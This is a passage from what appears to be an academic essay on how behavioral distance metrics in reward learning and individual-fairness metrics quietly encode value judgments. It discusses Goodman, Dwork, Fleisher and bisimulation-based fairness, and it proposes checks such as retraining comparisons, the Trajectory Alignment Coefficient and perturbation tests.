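| A | no | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | yes |
| D | yes | yes | no |

On the first two properties, A agrees with B once, with C once and with D not at all. With the third property included, every pair of trips agrees on exactly one of the three. Every pair is also equal if we count the groups that two trips share. Four trips can form 16 groups, including the empty one, and any two trips are together in exactly four of them. With n things, any two are together in 2ⁿ⁻² groups.

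The third property looks contrived only because we started from the other two. If we start from "late" and "exactly one of the two", we have to define going around the laptop as having exactly one of those properties, and it looks contrived instead. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, groups the theorem with Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. We ignore such properties because they don't matter to us, not for any logical reason.

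*Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) treats the conclusion as absurd and looks for an assumption to reject, such as one about infinity. Psychologists have mostly responded by giving some features more weight than others. In Amos Tversky's 1977 model, similarity rises with the weight of the features two things share and falls with the weight of those only one has. The weights can change with context, so the model handles Goodman's examples and is still precise. But someone has to set the weights, and whoever gives the laptop a weight of zero has decided that the laptop doesn't matter.

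Goodman adds that once we name the property two things share, the word "similar" is superfluous. A designer can test a claim like "A and B are similar," which sounds like a measurement, by restating it as "A and B differ only by a delay, and the delay doesn't matter." The restatement shows what the designer has assumed about the delay, and the person waiting for coffee can dispute that assumption.

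### Treating similar people similarly

Researchers who study fair algorithms have debated a close parallel for over a decade. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose that a system is fair if it treats any two people similarly when they are similar for the task at hand. This principle is called individual fairness. If M(x) is the set of outcome probabilities that the system gives person x, the rule is

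D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d measures how different two people are and D how differently the system treats them. This is the smoothness condition with K = 1 and people in place of trajectories.

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) describes two college applicants with nearly the same grades and test scores but different family wealth. A metric that ignores wealth puts them at distance 0.01. If the system gives one a 90% chance of admission and the other 70%, the difference of 0.2 exceeds that distance and breaks the fairness rule. But if the designer had counted wealth as relevant and put the applicants at distance 0.25, the same decisions would pass.

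Whoever chooses the metric therefore has to answer the moral question. Dwork and colleagues suggest using the best approximation that society can agree on. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) objects that similarity between people is an "essentially contested construct", and that papers on individual fairness often play down how hard it is to measure.

Fleisher raises four objections. The first is that a system can treat similar people similarly and still be unfair. For example, a college that rejects everyone satisfies the rule. A defender could say the policy is wrong for some reason other than unfairness, but Fleisher thinks a capable applicant could rightly call it unfair. In reward learning, a model that gives every behavior the same reward satisfies the smoothness condition under any distance, so meeting the condition doesn't make a reward good.

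Fleisher also objects to metrics learned from human judges, because averaging many judgments removes random errors but keeps any prejudice the judges share. Fleisher recommends also checking how the system treats whole groups, since some biases appear only in aggregate results.

The third objection is that people must decide what is fair before they can build the metric. Fleisher imagines two universities whose admissions systems both take race into account. One has learned to favor white applicants by imitating the admissions committee's past decisions. This preference predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to offset bias in the test. A designer can build a metric under which either system passes, so the rule can't distinguish them. One reply is that a metric still helps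 to combine moral judgments that people have already made. Fleisher finds this reply promising, but it still requires people to make those judgments first.

The last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who has done charity work, and Claire, who has won science prizes. It still can't decide after Claire gains 20 points on a test, although it clearly prefers Claire with the higher score to Claire with the lower one. If a metric represents merit as distance from an ideal applicant, and being undecided means equal distance, then Bridget must be as far from the ideal as Claire with either score. But the two versions of Claire must also be at different distances, which is impossible. Treating small differences as ties doesn't help, because 20 points are enough to separate the two versions of Claire. Fleisher considers a partial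 ranking instead, but this would not show how large the differences are.

Robot owners can face similar dilemmas. An owner torn between a quick trip past the laptop and a slow detour may stay torn even if the quick trip becomes one second faster. CLARIFY, which treats two behaviors as similar when people skip the comparison between them, would pull both versions of the quick trip toward the detour while pushing the two versions apart.

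Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, adds that learning the metric leads to a regress. If a second algorithm produces the metric, someone has to check that algorithm for fairness too, and checking it by the same rule requires yet another metric. Equally accurate algorithms may also produce very different metrics. Dwork and colleagues suggested that people could have a say in how the system compares them with others. Eva replies that a person who is optimistic about race relations might choose a metric that hides racial bias.

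Eva prefers a test that needs no distance between individuals. It requires the gap between two groups' average risk scores to equal the gap between their actual rates of the predicted outcome. If 30% of one group and 20% of another default on loans, their average predicted risks should differ by 10 percentage points. The test can miss unfairness within a group, such as swapping the scores of a reliable and an unreliable borrower, but Eva argues that other group tests would usually catch this.

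A reward learner could use a similar test. Among pairs of trips that differ only in delay, the model's average predicted preference for the punctual trip should match the share of people who choose it. If people choose it 90% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the model isn't capturing their preference for punctuality. But a designer will run this test only after considering that delay might matter.

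### Using bisimulation to make groups equal

A bisimulation distance is usually calculated from a given reward and measures how alike two states are. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* reverses this. The designer decides that two groups of people should count as alike, and the method changes the reward until the distance between them is small. It can also change what the agent observes, such as by raising a disadvantaged borrower's recorded credit score more after a repayment. The agent then trains in the usual way, without a separate fairness constraint.

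The method works because the distance between two states limits the difference in their values. If the groups are close, the agent expects to earn about the same from each. In the tests, one agent decided who got loans and another decided who got into college. The table compares PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without these changes. Recall is the agent's acceptance rate among people who would have repaid or graduated.

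| Simulated task | Method | Recall, advantaged group | Recall, disadvantaged group | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, repayment depends on credit score | PPO | 0.95 | 0.42 | 3,869 |
| | PPO with bisimulation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3,583 |
| Loans, repayment also depends on a hidden trait | PPO | 0.94 | 0.35 | 2,013 |
| | PPO with bisimulation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,116 |
| College admissions | PPO | 1.00 | 0.22 | 194 |
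| | PPO with bisimulation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 192 |

An agent that accepted everyone would also have a recall of 1.00, so recall doesn't show how selective the agents were. The returns suggest that the changes did little harm to performance, and on the second loan task the return rose slightly. ELBERT-PO, an existing method with a direct fairness constraint, did about as well on loans and slightly worse on admissions.

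The method also relies on a moral choice about whom to compare. The groups may have very different credit scores, so the researchers match people by their rank within their own group. A borrower in the top quarter of one group counts as the counterpart of a borrower in the top quarter of the other, even if their scores differ. Many people would defend this choice and others would reject it, but they can debate it because the paper describes it openly.

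### When a distance settles a question unnoticed

A designer shouldn't avoid all such choices, because a learner without any bias can't generalize. There are 24 ways to rank the four mug trips without ties. The owner's preference for C over A leaves 12 of them, and D beats B in half of those. Without further assumptions, the learner can't tell from the owner's answer whether B or D is better.

A distance therefore isn't objectionable just because it favors some generalizations over others. It settles a question of value unnoticed when three conditions hold together:

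1. The distance merges behaviors that the affected people value differently.
2. Later labels cannot undo the merger.
3. Nobody has recorded the choice or examined its effects.

If the first condition fails, the merger is harmless. For example, a distance that ignores the color of the mug merges many trips, but few owners will mind. If only the second fails, the distance is a starting assumption that people can correct. If only the third fails, the merger may still be wrong, but the people it affects can object to something specific.

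Whether the second condition holds depends partly on how many labels a project can collect. Suppose a Gaussian process has a typical reward size of 1, and people choose the better of two trips 80% of the time. If the trips are one bandwidth apart, the model needs about 7 answers comparing them to predict a 67% chance that people choose the better one. If they are a tenth of a bandwidth apart, it needs about 520. At distance zero, no number of answers is enough. A project that can collect only 100 labels may therefore be unable to undo a merger that more labels could undo.

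Dynamic time warping (DTW), which ignores waiting, can meet all three conditions. Imagine a person who can't get up and depends on the robot for a drink. This person cares a great deal whether it arrives now or in an hour, but DTW puts the two trips at distance 0 if they follow the same path. Whether later labels can correct this depends on how the designer uses the distance. (Plain DTW doesn't work in a Gaussian process, so the first row assumes a modified version that still ignores waiting.)

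| Use of DTW | Effect on a trip that arrives an hour late | Can later labels undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring similarity inside the reward model | It always gets the same reward as the punctual trip | No |
| Spreading labels | It gets the same pseudo-labels as the punctual trip | Yes, if the reward model can detect waiting and people answer enough questions about it |
| Modeling human choice | It counts as a copy of the punctual trip | Yes, because the two can still get different rewards |
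| Selecting questions by the distance between trips | The robot never asks people to compare it with the punctual trip | Only if someone adds such questions |
| Rewarding novelty | An agent that finds the late trip first gets no bonus for finding the punctual one | Only if the agent finds both anyway |

In the last two rows, labels about waiting would correct the reward model, but the distance keeps people from supplying them. The way designers collect labels can have the same effect. Labelers who watch clips of one or two seconds can't see an hour's delay, and they may not be the people who wait.

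The third condition can hold even if the designer documents the distance. A designer who notes that "DTW handles differences in speed" has recorded the formula, but not that waiting no longer counts as a difference between behaviors. To examine the choice, the designer would need to ask people who depend on the robot whether they mind waiting.

These conditions don't separate disputed values from plain mistakes. The reward model that couldn't tell full spoons from empty ones met the first two, but nobody would defend spilling the food. The distinction matters when people disagree, for example about delays. A learner that keeps delay as a separate feature may need more labels from owners who don't mind delays, without serving them any better. Whether to ask them for those extra labels for the sake of owners who do mind is also a value judgment, which the designer should record.

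### Distances learned from people

Goodman's remarks on laboratory research suggest that learning the distance from human judgments does not take the decision entirely away from the designer. Psychologists can map how alike two colors or pitches seem by running many comparisons, but Goodman argues that the results "create rather than reflect" a measure of similarity, because they hold for laboratory conditions. The maps can then influence everyday judgments as much as those judgments influence the maps.

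SIRL told participants in advance which two features mattered, so the learned distance partly reflects that briefing. The choice of trajectories also affects the distance. Tversky found that people tend to disregard a feature shared by everything in a comparison, and to notice it when something without it is added. If every trip in a similarity query is punctual, delay can't affect the answer. When a distance relies on a pretrained network, as VOTP's does, it also reflects choices that other people made for other purposes.

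Choosing the judges raises Fleisher's worry about shared bias. Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes learning a metric from a qualified and fair-minded "human fairness arbiter", but leaves open who qualifies. For *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision* (2019), Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues collected judgments about predicting whether defendants will reoffend and fitted similarity metrics to those judgments. They assume that people's judgments express the fairness metric those people actually hold.

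Adding judges doesn't correct an error they all make, such as overlooking waiting because the clips are short.

With a learned distance, the people who select the examples, brief the judges and do the judging therefore make the choice. A learned distance still has an advantage over a formula, because researchers can repeat the process with different people and a neutral briefing, then see what changes. *Proceed with Caution* argues that under structural injustice, people who rely on algorithms should deliberate about which cases are relevantly similar. Nobody can do that for every step a robot takes, so the deliberation has to happen when designers choose the distance and when someone tests it.

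### Four checks

Passing a test doesn't prove that a distance is harmless. In *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher treats fairness criteria as evidence whose strength depends on the task and on what the people involved already know. The same applies to the checks here. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence. For a behavioral distance, that evidence could be a pair of behaviors that the model treats as the same but an affected person sees as different.

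The designer can keep the labels and settings fixed, train a second reward model with a different distance, and look for behaviors that the two models rank differently. Training each version several times shows how much of the difference is due to chance. Christian and colleagues did something close to this when they compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma.

Comparing the models shows where they disagree, but only people can say which is right. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how well a reward matches a set of human preferences. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, define it as

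TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs tied only in the person's answers. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Unlike many measures of reward quality, it doesn't require knowing the true reward.

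Suppose the owner prefers C to A and also minds delays, so the full ranking is C, D, A, B. A Gaussian process that learns only from the answer "C over A" gives these results:

| Distance | Resulting ranking | P | Q | X₀ | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTW, modified for use as a kernel | C and D tied, then A and B tied | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Step by step, h = 2 | C, D, B, A | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

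DTW gets the higher score, even though a model that uses it can never learn about delay. The list of disagreements is more useful than the score here because it shows which pairs to ask people about. The two models disagree about exactly two pairs, A and B, and C and D, and the behaviors in each pair differ only in delay.

Muslimani and colleagues tested TAC as an aid for people tuning a reward by hand. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, based on one expert's preferences. Agents trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen TAC scores and 20% if not. The study was small, and the practitioners still adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average. They also trained reward models to maximize a smooth version of TAC, but this training can't separate merged behaviors,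 because their rewards are always equal.

Retraining misses anything that neither distance measures. If the recordings contain only the mug's position, neither DTW nor optimal transport will show that people care whether the mug is tilted.

If the distance is right, people should have no strong preference between behaviors that it places very close together. To test this, the designer can sample such pairs and ask affected people to choose, with "no difference" as an option. Each person should see some pairs again later, in reversed order, to separate real preferences from guesses. If 20 people choose between two behaviors that they value equally, 16 or more will pick the same one only about 1.2% of the time, so a split that lopsided is a good reason to look more closely at the pair.

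CLARIFY already collects this kind of data to avoid unclear pairs, and the same data could also be used to find close pairs that people find easy to rank.

This check can miss disagreement between people. If half of them strongly prefer one trip and half strongly prefer the other, the split is 50:50, just as if nobody cared. Repeated answers from the same person can reveal the disagreement. The check also fails if the clips don't show the difference. A random sample may also miss a rare but serious merger.

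A designer can compare the distance with affected people's judgments of similarity. People see three behaviors and pick the two most alike, without being told which features matter, and the designer counts how often the distance picks the same pair. Random guessing would agree a third of the time, and the rate at which people agree with each other gives a realistic upper limit. Ilvento and Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in separate studies, collect human judgments to build a metric, but a designer can also set some judgments aside to test a metric.

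An average can hide a minority's objections. If the distance matches nine people in ten on every query and the tenth on only half, overall agreement is still 95%, so the designer should report results for separate groups and individuals. A more basic problem is that people can find two trips similar and still value them differently. The person waiting for a drink may agree that the punctual and late trips look almost the same but still prefer the punctual one. Comparing the distance with people's similarity judgments is therefore weaker evidence about values than asking which they prefer of two trips the distance places close together.

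The tester changes one detail of a behavior and measures how much the reward changes. Some edits should make no difference, such as changing a mug's color or paraphrasing a sentence. Others should matter, such as filling the mug, adding "not" to an instruction, or inserting an hour's wait. To judge whether a change in reward is large, the tester compares it with the usual spread of rewards.

*reWordBench* (2025) applies the first kind of edit to reward models for language, rewriting their inputs in ways that should preserve the meaning or the correct ranking. Leading reward models became much less accurate, and some fell below chance. Training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust, including to other kinds of edits.

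Such a benchmark mainly detects over-splitting, where the model changes its score because of differences that don't matter. A model that gave every answer the same score would never score a paraphrase differently. Detecting over-merging requires edits that should change the score, such as the negations Cao used to test embeddings. Single edits also miss features that matter only in combination, such as a mug's height, which matters only when a laptop is below it.

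The list of edits reflects the tester's values. Someone who thinks waiting is unimportant will put an added delay among the edits that should make no difference. Training the reward model to pass that test would then teach it to treat delayed and undelayed behavior as the same, which is the kind of merger the test was meant to find. The people who will live with the robot should therefore help write the list, and the designer should publish it with the results.
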